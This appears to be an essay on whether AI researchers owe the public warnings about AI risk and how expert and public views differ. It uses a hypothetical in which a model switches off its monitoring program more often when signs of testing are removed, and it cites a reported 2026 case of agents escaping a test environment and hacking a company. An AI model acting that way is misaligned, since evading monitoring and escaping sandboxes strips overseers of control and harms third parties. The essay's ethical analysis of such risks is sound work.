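# What AI scientists owe the public and policymakers about risk, and how far experts and the public understand each other

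## Experts, the public and policymakers: the questions and the evidence

The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in the week of 8 September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

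People with inside knowledge of AI have told outsiders that it might kill them, and the outsiders have no good way to check. This raises the ethical question of what AI researchers owe to people who cannot test their claims. Philosophers speak of a duty to warn, which obliges anyone with special knowledge of a threat to tell the people in danger or those who can protect them. The question is pressing with AI because the people who know most about the risks are not the people most exposed to them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about a long list of AI risks. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable and assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers, governments and other rule-makers.

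The gap between what experts and everyone else believe can be measured, and it may be smaller than the September episode suggests. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (cited in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

Another question is how open disagreement among experts affects public trust in scientists. Sanger and Volz point out that many computer scientists think the warnings are overblown, so a voter who wants to follow the experts must first choose between them. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a researcher might owe the public a warning that nobody believes, and the public might share researchers' fears without trusting the researchers.

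Policymakers are the elected politicians and officials who make or prepare public decisions. Most can check a technical claim no better than other citizens can, but they have advisers and must decide whether to act.

### Who counts as an AI expert

In the broad sense, an AI expert is anyone with specialist knowledge of AI or its effects. Some AI experts build AI systems, mostly in companies, and others study the technology in universities or government. Both groups have first-hand technical knowledge of how AI systems work, and the term AI researcher covers both. Economists, lawyers, security analysts and sociologists who study the technology's effects on the world are also AI experts, though many of them could not train a model.

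Pollsters define "expert" to suit their purpose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published within the past year in six leading AI venues. The 350 experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* are foreign policy specialists. For its annual survey, covered in Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), the insurer AXA asked 4,345 risk specialists to rank 20 dangers, and they put AI and big data first. A headline could call any of these groups "experts", but readers would not know from that word what kind of knowledge the respondents had.

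The choice of experts changes the answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Staff in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27, and researchers who specialise in AI safety 1.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly towards agreement, but two thirds of it were academics. If the three groups had counted equally, the average would have been about 2.8, slightly towards disagreement. The survey is weak evidence for much beyond this. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their averages on all nine of his statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that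 only seven of them answered.

Building a system also does not by itself qualify a person to forecast its effects on society. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that its respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and that they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence the course of AI. How many jobs a system displaces depends on wages, law and how firms reorganise their work. Whether a model's instructions lead to a biological attack depends on materials and laboratory skill as well as on the instructions. Engineers have no special knowledge of these factors. Their knowledge bears more directly on how the system itself will behave, for example whether it can tell a safety test from real use, and economists have to rely on others' expertise for such questions.

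Politicians do not always make these distinctions. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policy leaders have often deferred to an "AI expert community" in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers overlap. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many eminent people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded by presenting its message as a view all experts shared, although the field was deeply divided.

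Some scholars would broaden the definition of an expert further. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) includes "experiential experts", people who have lived with a system's effects, alongside subject specialists. Their experience is more relevant to some dangers than others. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system knows something about the harm that the system's designer may not, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

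### Which dangers are in dispute

"AI risk" is as loose a term as "AI expert". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Arguments about warnings divide the risks slightly differently, because one malfunction, loss of control, attracts most of the controversy.

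- **Misuse** is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool. Criminal and state-linked groups already use it in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.
- **Accidents** happen when a system fails and nobody meant harm: it invents facts, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice. AI agents, which act with little supervision, raise the stakes because a human has less chance to step in.
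- **Effects on jobs and information** need neither a villain nor a fault. They can follow from millions of people using systems that work as intended. Evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in exposed occupations such as writing.
- **Loss of control** means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

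According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence for these dangers is robust for cyberattacks and AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

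Loss of control is the hardest case. The report judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The Los Angeles Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI discovered its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked a private company. The incident made loss of control less hypothetical, though it did not meet the report's definition because people could still stop the agents. Even Hubinger stressed that present models pose relatively little risk and that his concern was with later, superintelligent systems, according to the International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

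An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The term refers to the severity of the outcome, whatever the cause. A group that used AI to design a pathogen, for example, might in principle cause extinction without any machine escaping control. "Catastrophic" usually has a much lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues' panel applied it to outcomes with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions. On that definition, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took additional precautions. Hubinger's figure was also 10% or more, but it was for the death of everyone within ten years, so neither estimate confirms the other.

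Experts who agree that AI is dangerous, or who both tick "very concerned" in a survey, may also have quite different dangers in mind. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises the views that the magazine WIRED gathered from specialists in several fields. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, feared the use of AI models in running nuclear systems, and objected that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, named engineered pathogens. Natalie Foster, who works on economic policy, named the effects of automation on workers. In AXA's survey, the most common worry was about human rights, bias and the misuse of data, given by 34% of both experts and the public.

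### Gaps of knowledge, values and trust

When a researcher and a senator disagree about whether to slow AI down, the senator may lack facts or understanding that the researcher has. This is a knowledge gap, and a good explanation should narrow it. Or they may agree on every fact but weigh the harms and benefits differently, which is a values gap. Or the senator may understand the claim but suspect the researcher of being dishonest, incompetent or self-interested. This is a trust gap, and explaining the same claim more clearly may not narrow it.

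The September exchanges contain all of these, often in the same person. Trump said that his concern was losing the AI race with China. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still consider losing the race the greater danger, though that would take an unusual view of what is at stake. According to the Los Angeles Times, the president also said of AI systems, "We'll always have something to stop them." 35% of Field's respondents agreed with a very similar statement, that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, so his remark can't simply be put down to ignorance. An adviser who wanted to correct him would have to explain why the experts who disagree know better, rather than just cite how many of them there are.

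A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. More technical detail might not have persuaded this lawmaker, who objected to the kind of person who makes such forecasts. There was also a knowledge gap, which the lawmaker had chosen not to close, thinking it "a waste" for staff to learn a great deal about AI when a select committee could do that work.

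A company's financial interests can make both its warnings and its reassurances harder to trust. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that some investors put at up to $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*. A suspicious listener can take a warning from such a company as advertising for how powerful its product is, and a reassurance as a sales pitch. Coxon gave up his equity when he left, Solender reports, which is some evidence that he meant what he said, though not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

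Values also shape the earlier decision about what to measure. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* leaves open what counts as a harm, how to rank harms and who decides. Technical skill does not give anyone authority on these questions. An AI researcher who says that extinction deserves more attention than biased decisions about welfare is judging both how likely each harm is and how much it matters, and the public has reason to defer, at most, on the likelihood.

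Party differences also suggest that knowledge alone doesn't explain people's views of AI risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Technical understanding is unlikely to differ so sharply by party. The size of the gap depends on the question, however. Roser notes that when the Pew Research Center asked in June whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said they were.

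The deficit model is the view that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, so more information would increase their trust. This leads to two testable predictions: people who know more should be more trusting, and people who receive information should move towards the experts' views. The model developed around technologies that most experts thought safe and much of the public feared. With AI, some of the best-informed people are the most alarmed, so the same reasoning can instead suggest that the public is too calm because it has not been told enough.

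### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a principle, or whether two duties conflict, but not what people believe or whether a warning will work. A historical case covers the whole course of a warning, including its downsides and how people received it. However, historians tend to study famous cases, and any one of them may differ from AI in the respect that matters. The observed record of AI warnings is about AI itself, but nobody can rerun events without the warning. Congress showed more interest after Coxon's post, for example, but that was also after a summer of hacking by AI agents. A survey measures how beliefs are spread across a group at one date, not whether they are true. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel's probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. An experiment can isolate a cause by assigning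 messages at random, as Field did when he gave each respondent one of four texts about technology. But it usually measures a reaction minutes later to a short text, which may not resemble the effect of years of news from rival sources.

Survey results need particular care because they are the most widely repeated. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, but the figures varied considerably with the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% gave a positive one. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% expected more good. The negative shares were similar, at 52% and 55%. Roser excluded polls of volunteers who sign up online, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited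 panel.

Even a well-sampled poll can't show what people mean by their answers if the question is vague. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival could put the probability that AI ends it at one in a thousand or one in two. Roser takes the 73% who are concerned to believe that AI poses a risk to human survival, but we cannot tell from the poll whether they think the danger is larger or smaller than Hubinger does.

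## Arguments for and against a duty to warn

Few people deny that AI researchers may warn the public about a danger, but people disagree about whether researchers have a duty to do so. Such a duty would be a forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation to bring something about or prevent it, whereas blame concerns what someone has already done. A person can have a forward-looking responsibility for a danger she did not help create.

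A hypothetical case helps test the arguments. Ruth runs safety tests at an AI company that plans to release a new model in three weeks. The model works on customers' computers while a monitoring program records what it does. Ruth ran 100 trials. In 50 of them, the instructions contained signs of a test, and the model left the monitoring program running every time. In the other 50, she removed those signs, and the model switched the program off four times. Even if the signs made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that all four failures occurred in the trials without them, so the difference may be due to chance. Nine of her colleagues can see the results.

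### Five grounds for a duty

There are at least five reasons why someone like Ruth might have a duty to warn. Each combines a fact about her with a moral principle.

| Ground | Premise about the researcher | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Superior knowledge | She knows of a danger that others cannot discover for themselves | Anyone who knows of such a danger ought to tell the people exposed to it |
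| Capacity to help | She can reduce the harm by speaking, at a modest cost | Anyone who can reduce a serious harm at a modest cost ought to do so |
| Position | She is close to the people who will decide | Whoever is best placed to act ought to act |
| Contribution | Her work helped to create the danger | People who create a danger ought to warn those they expose to it |
| Public funding | Taxpayers paid for her research | People who pay for research are entitled to hear what it reveals about their safety |

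The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defends the argument from knowledge. According to Scientific American's *Scientists’ powers and ways they shouldn’t use them*, she holds that scientists' special abilities create obligations, including a duty to use research findings for the public good as well as a duty to make sure that research harms nobody. The argument is strongest for facts that only insiders can see, such as Ruth's four trials, which nobody outside the company can discover unless someone tells them. It is weaker for forecasts, such as Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Other well-informed researchers reject his estimate, and outsiders can at least read the arguments on both sides. He may still owe people an honest account of what he thinks, but they depend on him less than Ruth's customers depend on her.

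Capacity is a more demanding ground for a duty to warn, because it applies only if speaking would do some good. A driver who sees that a bridge has collapsed should flag down the cars behind her, but she has no such duty if the road is empty. Bertrand Russell relied on capacity in a 1960 essay on the social responsibilities of scientists. He thought scientists had a duty to answer colleagues who misled the public about nuclear weapons, because only scientists had the authority to do so.

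The moral premise also includes the condition "at a modest cost", which warning may not meet. *Organizing for Public Interest Science*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, describes industrial scientists as perfectly situated to see the hazards of their employers' products, but says that "troublemakers" usually have their careers stalled or ended. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, accepts that the burden on the most capable person can justify giving a responsibility to someone else. A professor with a permanent post could speak more safely than Ruth but has not seen the trials, so in this case the risk to Ruth's career is a reason to protect her rather than to look for someone else.

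Ruth's position gives her a stronger duty to warn than an equally skilled researcher at another company, because she can walk into the release manager's office. But if only people close to a decision had to warn, companies would have an incentive to keep their safety staff out of meetings, since that would free them of the duty. Position can therefore add to a duty that has another basis, but lacking it shouldn't cancel the duty.

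The argument from contribution resembles the "polluter pays" principle in climate policy, as Hedlund notes. It has the advantage of not depending on a general duty to help strangers. A firm that sells ladders with a weak rung must tell its customers because otherwise it is exposing them to a fall. But contributions to AI are hard to trace. Someone who published a training method ten years ago may have contributed to nearly every current model without knowing anything about Ruth's model. An outside critic who has contributed nothing may also understand the danger better than the builders do. Contribution therefore strengthens the duty for people who build AI systems, but it doesn't excuse everyone else.

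For AI, public funding is the weakest of the five arguments. Woolley, in *Scientists As Advocates*, proposed that members of the science community spend one hour a week communicating with the public, because public money will keep flowing only if the public gets value in return. That appeals to self-interest, so a scientist who didn't need the money could ignore it. The moral version in the table is better, since people who paid for a finding have a claim to hear it. But it applies mainly to universities and public institutes, and private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Ruth's salary comes from investors and customers, and it would be odd if she therefore owed the public less than a university researcher did.

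### Foreseeable harm

Hedlund and her Lund University colleague Erik Persson give the most developed account of how far such duties reach for AI. They ask how far AI researchers are responsible for effects beyond their immediate task. They hold that people can be responsible only for what they can affect, and they assign responsibility according to capacity and position. In their view, AI researchers are more capable and better placed than most people, so they have more responsibility, though only within their field.

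A person can fail in this responsibility by being reckless, which means knowingly imposing an unjustified risk on others, or by being negligent, which means not knowing about the risk when they should have. Speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital may be justified, but speeding for fun is reckless, and a driver who never thinks about speed is negligent. If Ruth's company had tested the model only with instructions that revealed it was a test, it might have been negligent. Now that she knows about the four failures, she would be reckless to approve the release without looking further. This is true even if the failures might be a fluke, because she knows there is a risk even if she doesn't know how large it is.

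Hedlund and Persson apply the distinction to a harder case, in which the technology works as its designers intended. A programmer writes an algorithm that recommends posts on a social network to keep people on the site, so that the company can sell more advertising. The algorithm also shows users mostly what they already agree with, which may damage democratic debate. The programmer did not intend this. Hedlund and Persson hold that she is responsible for avoiding the damage only if she could have foreseen it.

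Hedlund and Persson acknowledge a problem with this limit. People outside the field usually cannot tell what an expert could have foreseen, so she could escape responsibility by pleading ignorance. The limit also gives companies a reason to discourage their staff from looking for risks. Hedlund and Persson respond that AI experts must make a reasonable effort to find out how their work may affect safety and democracy, even when no manager has asked them to.

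Much then depends on what counts as reasonable. An afternoon of extra tests surely does and a year of unpaid research surely does not, but most real cases lie in between. General-purpose AI also raises the opposite difficulty, because almost every harm is foreseeable in outline. Any developer can predict that somebody will use a chatbot for fraud. A duty to warn of everything foreseeable would produce long lists of dangers that few people would read. It would be better to limit the duty to cases where the researcher knows something specific enough to change what the listener does. Ruth's result meets this test, because a customer who heard of it could add a second monitor or wait.

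### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a large AI system, and each can truthfully say that the outcome didn't depend on them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible for an outcome but no individual member meets the conditions for being responsible. In Hedlund's example, several contractors work on one project. Each answers for her own part, but the result may be more than the sum of the parts, and none of them can reasonably answer for all of it.

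A warning can go unmade because each person who could give it expects someone else to. Suppose that each of the ten people who can see Ruth's results has a 20% chance of reporting them, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 11%. If each person's chance falls to 5% on learning that nine others know, the chance that nobody reports rises to about 60%. Nobody has behaved much worse, but the public will probably not be warned.

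Hedlund and Persson's solution is to assign the duty to AI experts as a professional collective. They argue that people choose to enter a profession and take on its standards when they do. Its members also know more together than any one of them does, so they can foresee harms that no single programmer could. Hedlund and Persson conclude that the collective is responsible "to some extent" for the foreseeable consequences of AI. They qualify the claim partly because investors, managers, legislators and users also shape the technology, and partly because they fear giving experts too much power.

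The weak point is the assumption that AI researchers form a collective that can act. Doctors and nurses have licensing bodies that can set rules and expel people. No comparable body decides who may train a model, and researchers at rival companies have commercial reasons to hide results from one another. Hedlund and Persson define a group's knowledge as whatever its members would know if they shared it all effectively. The profession already knows about Ruth's trials by that standard, but it can do nothing about them until one of the ten speaks.

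A collective duty to warn is empty unless it creates duties for individuals. No researcher has to foresee every consequence of AI or warn of all of them. But she should share what the group needs to see a danger, and she should not obstruct or punish colleagues who do the same. She also has reason to help build routine channels, such as incident reports and independent reviews, so that warnings depend less on one person's courage. When those channels fail and she has good evidence that nobody else has spoken, the duty to warn becomes hers. This last claim is the most contestable. Some philosophers would say that she owes only her fair share, and that making up for nine silent colleagues is admirable but optional. That seems too lenient when the danger is serious and the extra effort is an email, but it is more plausible when speaking up would end her career.

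Russell saw the same structure in 1960. A scientist who resisted the powerful organisations on which his work depended ran a serious personal risk, and Russell did not condemn anyone for either choice. But he thought the risk would shrink if many scientists took it together, because the modern world could not do without them. If he was right, making it less risky for the next person to speak is one of the most useful things a researcher can do to help fulfil the collective duty.

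People who work on AI appear to find some of this reasoning natural. Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, interviewed people with influence over AI at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The interviewees differed on who should be responsible but tended to see influence as an important basis for responsibility, and several thought of responsibility in terms of concrete measures. Interviews can show how people reason, but not how common each view is among AI researchers, and the agreement does not prove that influence creates a duty. The interviewees' answers do suggest that a demand for specific actions would make more sense to them than a general appeal to conscience.

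### Bridgman's case for exemption

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, denied that society could make scientists responsible for what others did with their discoveries. When many physicists felt guilty after the atomic bomb, he told *Time* magazine, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." He set out his argument in "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a speech that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in 1948. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) places that argument in the context of his wider thought.

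Bridgman saw science as the free use of intelligence by individuals, and he wrote that in accepting the challenge of understanding nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps". He saw growing threats to that freedom in dependence on government money and in pressure on scientists to take responsibility for the consequences of their discoveries. If scientists must answer for every use of their work, someone has to decide which uses are acceptable, and whoever decides soon has a say in what scientists may study. The burden would also be enormous, since nobody can follow a discovery through all its later applications. Society enjoys the benefits of free inquiry and has laws and governments to control what people do with the results.

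Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, replied to him in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. As Jalloh explains, she separates two versions of his argument. The strong version is that knowledge is so valuable that no other consideration can outweigh it. Hardly anyone accepts this, because it would permit an experiment that killed everyone. The weaker version is that moral responsibility would burden science too heavily, given how much good science does. Douglas answers that everyone else has to avoid recklessness and negligence, so scientists need a special reason to be exempt. Scientists don't act as if they had such a reason. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody thinks this intruded on physics. Douglas adds that scientists must weigh the consequences of making a mistaken claim, a problem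 known as inductive risk.

Jalloh defends a third version. On his reading, Bridgman was describing which values belong inside scientific work, where a researcher should judge a theory by the evidence and by her own understanding. This leaves her free to take on other duties as a citizen, as Bridgman did. He studied the behaviour of uranium and plutonium under high pressure for the wartime bomb project, and in 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which called for peace in response to the hydrogen bomb. But he opposed the idea that society could impose such duties on scientists.

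In a 1946 letter, written shortly before the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, he worried that the scientists had not done enough to rule out an explosion of the ocean itself. He warned that if the public later learned they had taken "a stupendous chance", it might suppress scientific freedom altogether. He claimed this worried him more than the ocean blowing up, which would not much affect "a world of dead men". His concern was for science, but he reached the same practical conclusion as Douglas, that scientists who know of a possible catastrophe should do everything they can to guard against it.

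Bridgman's argument is therefore much stronger against a duty to control the uses of science than against a duty to warn. A duty to warn doesn't restrict what scientists study. Ruth can tell customers about the monitor in a few hours and go on studying whatever she likes. His argument also fits pure research better than product development. A physicist who measures a property of uranium may have no idea what it will lead to, but Ruth's company knows what it is about to sell and to whom.

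Bridgman could still reply that a duty that begins as a matter of conscience can turn into a rule, with officials deciding which results are alarming enough to report and which research is too alarming to do. This is a real drawback of legal enforcement and a reason to define any reporting rule narrowly, but it isn't a reason for Ruth to stay silent. On this point Bridgman and Russell were closer than their reputations suggest. Russell started from the premise that a scientist is also a citizen, and that citizens with a special skill should try to see that it serves the public interest. Bridgman could accept that a scientist might choose to do this, but he and Russell disagreed about whether other people could demand it.

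### Science, politics and the power of experts

Another objection appeals to a division of labour, in which scientists find out what is true and politicians decide what to do about it. Oppenheimer (1948), who had helped build the atomic bomb, gave a version of this objection in *Physics in the Contemporary World*. He argued that scientists cannot tell what their research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He thought their attempts to take responsibility for the results had been ineffective and would remain so, and at worst were a cover for the "corrupt intrusion" of scientists into fields they knew nothing about. In his view, a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigour of his science.

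The physicist Joseph Rotblat was more hopeful about what scientists could bring to politics. In a passage that Humanists UK reproduces, he says they are competent to warn society of the dangers, and suggests that the scientific method might also speed up progress on social and political problems. Oppenheimer had already doubted this, because politics has no equivalent of the experiment and errors can therefore go undetected. He seems to be right about politics, since an AI researcher's skill in testing models gives her no special insight into whether a treaty with China would hold.

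But none of this is an argument against warnings about the model itself. Oppenheimer accepted that scientists have "at least a collective if not an individual responsibility" to communicate the truths they find. Cummings, in *Public Policy Involvement Is The Duty Of All Scientists*, likewise argues that scientists have a duty to make sure policymakers have the information, though not to make policy themselves. The division of labour requires this, because politicians cannot decide well about a danger if the people who study it keep it to themselves.

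The democratic objection is more fundamental, because it concerns who gains power from the duty. Making someone responsible for an outcome also gives them a claim to influence it. Hedlund therefore treats assigning responsibility as a political act, one that can empower people as well as constrain them. She studied the early stages of the European Union's regulation of AI, including the work of an expert group that people from the AI industry dominated. The process gave designers and other technical experts the job of building ethics into AI systems, but it did not settle which values they should build in or who should choose them. If designers make these choices by default, they gain a power that nobody voted to give them. In the title of a 2024 talk, announced in Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024), Hedlund asks whether expert responsibility is "necessary but democratically undesirable".

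This is a good objection to a duty to steer AI. How far it also applies to a duty to warn depends on what happens if the scientist stays silent. If Ruth says nothing, the decision stays with her managers, who are also unelected and who know something the voters don't. A warning moves information from a small group to a larger one, which is usually good for democracy. *On Being a Scientist* takes this view in an extract reprinted in the National Academies' *Appendix M Extract from Report On Being a Scientist*. It asks scientists to explain their work so that members of the public can make informed decisions, and it criticises researchers who reserve that judgement for themselves because they think non-experts are unqualified.

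Warnings do have some power, however. Politicians and journalists have limited attention, so a prominent researcher who talks about extinction may push welfare algorithms or job losses off the agenda. Even researchers who only present facts choose which ones to present. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Scientists in Public Affairs* records the complaint that scientists were "pulling rank" by implying that their part in a discovery gave them extraordinary authority on its social effects. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by saying where their expertise ends and which colleagues disagree. Keeping quiet wouldn't remove it either, because the people still talking would then set the agenda.

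### What the duty includes

At a minimum, a duty to warn would require scientists to answer honestly when asked. Almost every critic would accept this, and Bridgman's own standard of intellectual integrity seems to require it. But honest answers protect people only if they know what to ask and the answers reach them. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) described how the US executive branch exploited its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of their advice. An adviser in that position could answer every question truthfully without the public learning the answers. Russell similarly worried that government leaders were too busy to look for facts and heard what their subordinates thought was good for them.

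Volunteering information goes further, and the argument from knowledge supports it most directly, because nobody can ask Ruth about a result they don't suspect exists. The purpose of volunteering is to reach people who can reduce the danger, so a researcher can start with her manager rather than a public statement. She can move on to a regulator, the customers or the press only if the people she has told do nothing or hide the problem.

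Researchers also have some duty to correct exaggerations. Many accept this when the exaggeration favours their opponents. A researcher who worries about extinction will readily correct a company that calls its model perfectly safe, but may let an alarmist headline pass because it helps her cause. Yet the reason for warning people is that they need an accurate picture to protect themselves, which is also a reason to correct exaggerated risks. When António Guterres presented the 2023 statement on extinction as a view that all experts shared, its signatories were in a good position to correct him. No researcher can answer every false claim about AI, but she has most reason to answer those about her own results or those made in her name.

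Refusing to take part is different from warning. Russell admired Michael Faraday, whom the British government consulted about poison gas during the Crimean War. Faraday replied that an attack was feasible but inhuman, and that he would have nothing to do with it. He could have answered the question without refusing the work, or refused the work without answering. In the Cold War some scientists gave up weapons research, and Dissent's *Arms and the Man* raises the charge that this was "a purely personal attempt to escape responsibility" for war. The charge has some force against someone who leaves without explanation, because she stops contributing to the danger but tells nobody about it, and she loses the access that would have let her discover the next problem. It has less force against someone who leaves in order to speak, as Coxon did, or because staying would mean helping with something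 seriously wrong, the reason people often give for Rotblat's departure from the atomic bomb project. A duty to refuse therefore needs its own argument, separate from the case for a duty to warn, based on how bad the work is and how much one person's help matters.

### Ruth's decision

Ruth's first obligation is to report the four failures in writing to whoever approves the release, say that there is about a 6% chance of such a split if the signs of a test make no difference, and ask for more trials. None of the objections applies here, because reporting requires little of her and gives her no power over policy. She has this obligation even though nine colleagues have seen the results, but she could ask whether any of them has already reported the problem.

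If the company runs 1,000 more trials and finds no difference between the marked and unmarked instructions, there is probably no danger to warn about, and a dramatic public statement would mislead people. She should keep a record of both sets of trials and answer honestly if anyone asks. If the failures return, and the company delays the release and repairs the model, she has little reason to go to the press. She might still urge the company to publish the finding, because other developers could have the same problem and the profession cannot foresee problems that its members hide.

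The hard case is when the failures return and the company releases the model anyway, telling customers that its tests found no such behaviour. The customers are then relying on a claim that they cannot check and that Ruth knows to be false. Her knowledge, her position and her part in the product are all reasons for her to tell someone outside the company. How much she must risk to do so is less clear. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and if speaking would end her career, Russell would not have condemned her for silence. But she can at least refuse to sign the safety report, since signing it would make her a party to the deception.

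If she does speak, the democratic objection should shape what she says. She can give the number of trials, the conditions and the failure rate, and explain what she doesn't know about the cause. She has no special authority to say that governments must ban such models, although she may argue for a ban as any citizen may. If a newspaper reports that the model is plotting to escape human control, she should correct it, since her trials showed only that the model sometimes switched off a monitor.

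## How sure a scientist should be, and whether to recommend policy

Many journals would not count Ruth's four failures as a finding, because the chance of getting such a split by luck alone is 6%, just above the usual 5% cut-off. With that cut-off, about one in twenty tests of an effect that doesn't exist will seem to find one. Ruth could reasonably move on if she were studying whether a model prefers one font to another. But she has seen signs that a model switches off its monitor, and whether she can ignore them depends on what happens if she is wrong.

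### The cost of a mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, applied this thought to all of science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but we would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that ethical judgements are part of a scientist's work, and not only when she chooses what to study. He quoted a statistics textbook as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual cut-offs. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had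 asked themselves the question in that form.

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. As Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, emergency departments put up with many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

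Rudner placed the value judgement at the end of research, when the scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. Douglas also finds it earlier, when scientists classify their evidence. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Labelling the doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while labelling them as healthy may leave people exposed.

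Ruth could face the same problem if one of her four failures were ambiguous. Suppose the monitor stopped just after the model had closed several programs to free up memory. If she labels this an accident, she has three failures instead of four, and the chance of such a split rises from 6% to 12%.

Douglas says in *Values in Science* that when scientists assess evidence, their values may help them decide how much is enough but may not count as evidence. Because customers could get hurt, Ruth may report four failures in 50 trials without waiting for more data, but she may not exaggerate the rate to four in ten. Other people can't see her reasoning, but they can see how she responds to new results. If 1,000 more trials show no difference and she is just as alarmed as before, either almost all she cares about is not missing a real danger, or she is treating her fears as evidence.

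### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he argued, scientists should report probabilities instead. In his example, tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both will serve one of them badly, but she can give both the probability and let each decide. AI results have at least as varied an audience, since an estimate of how often a model disables its monitor might reach a hospital, a games studio and a legislator.

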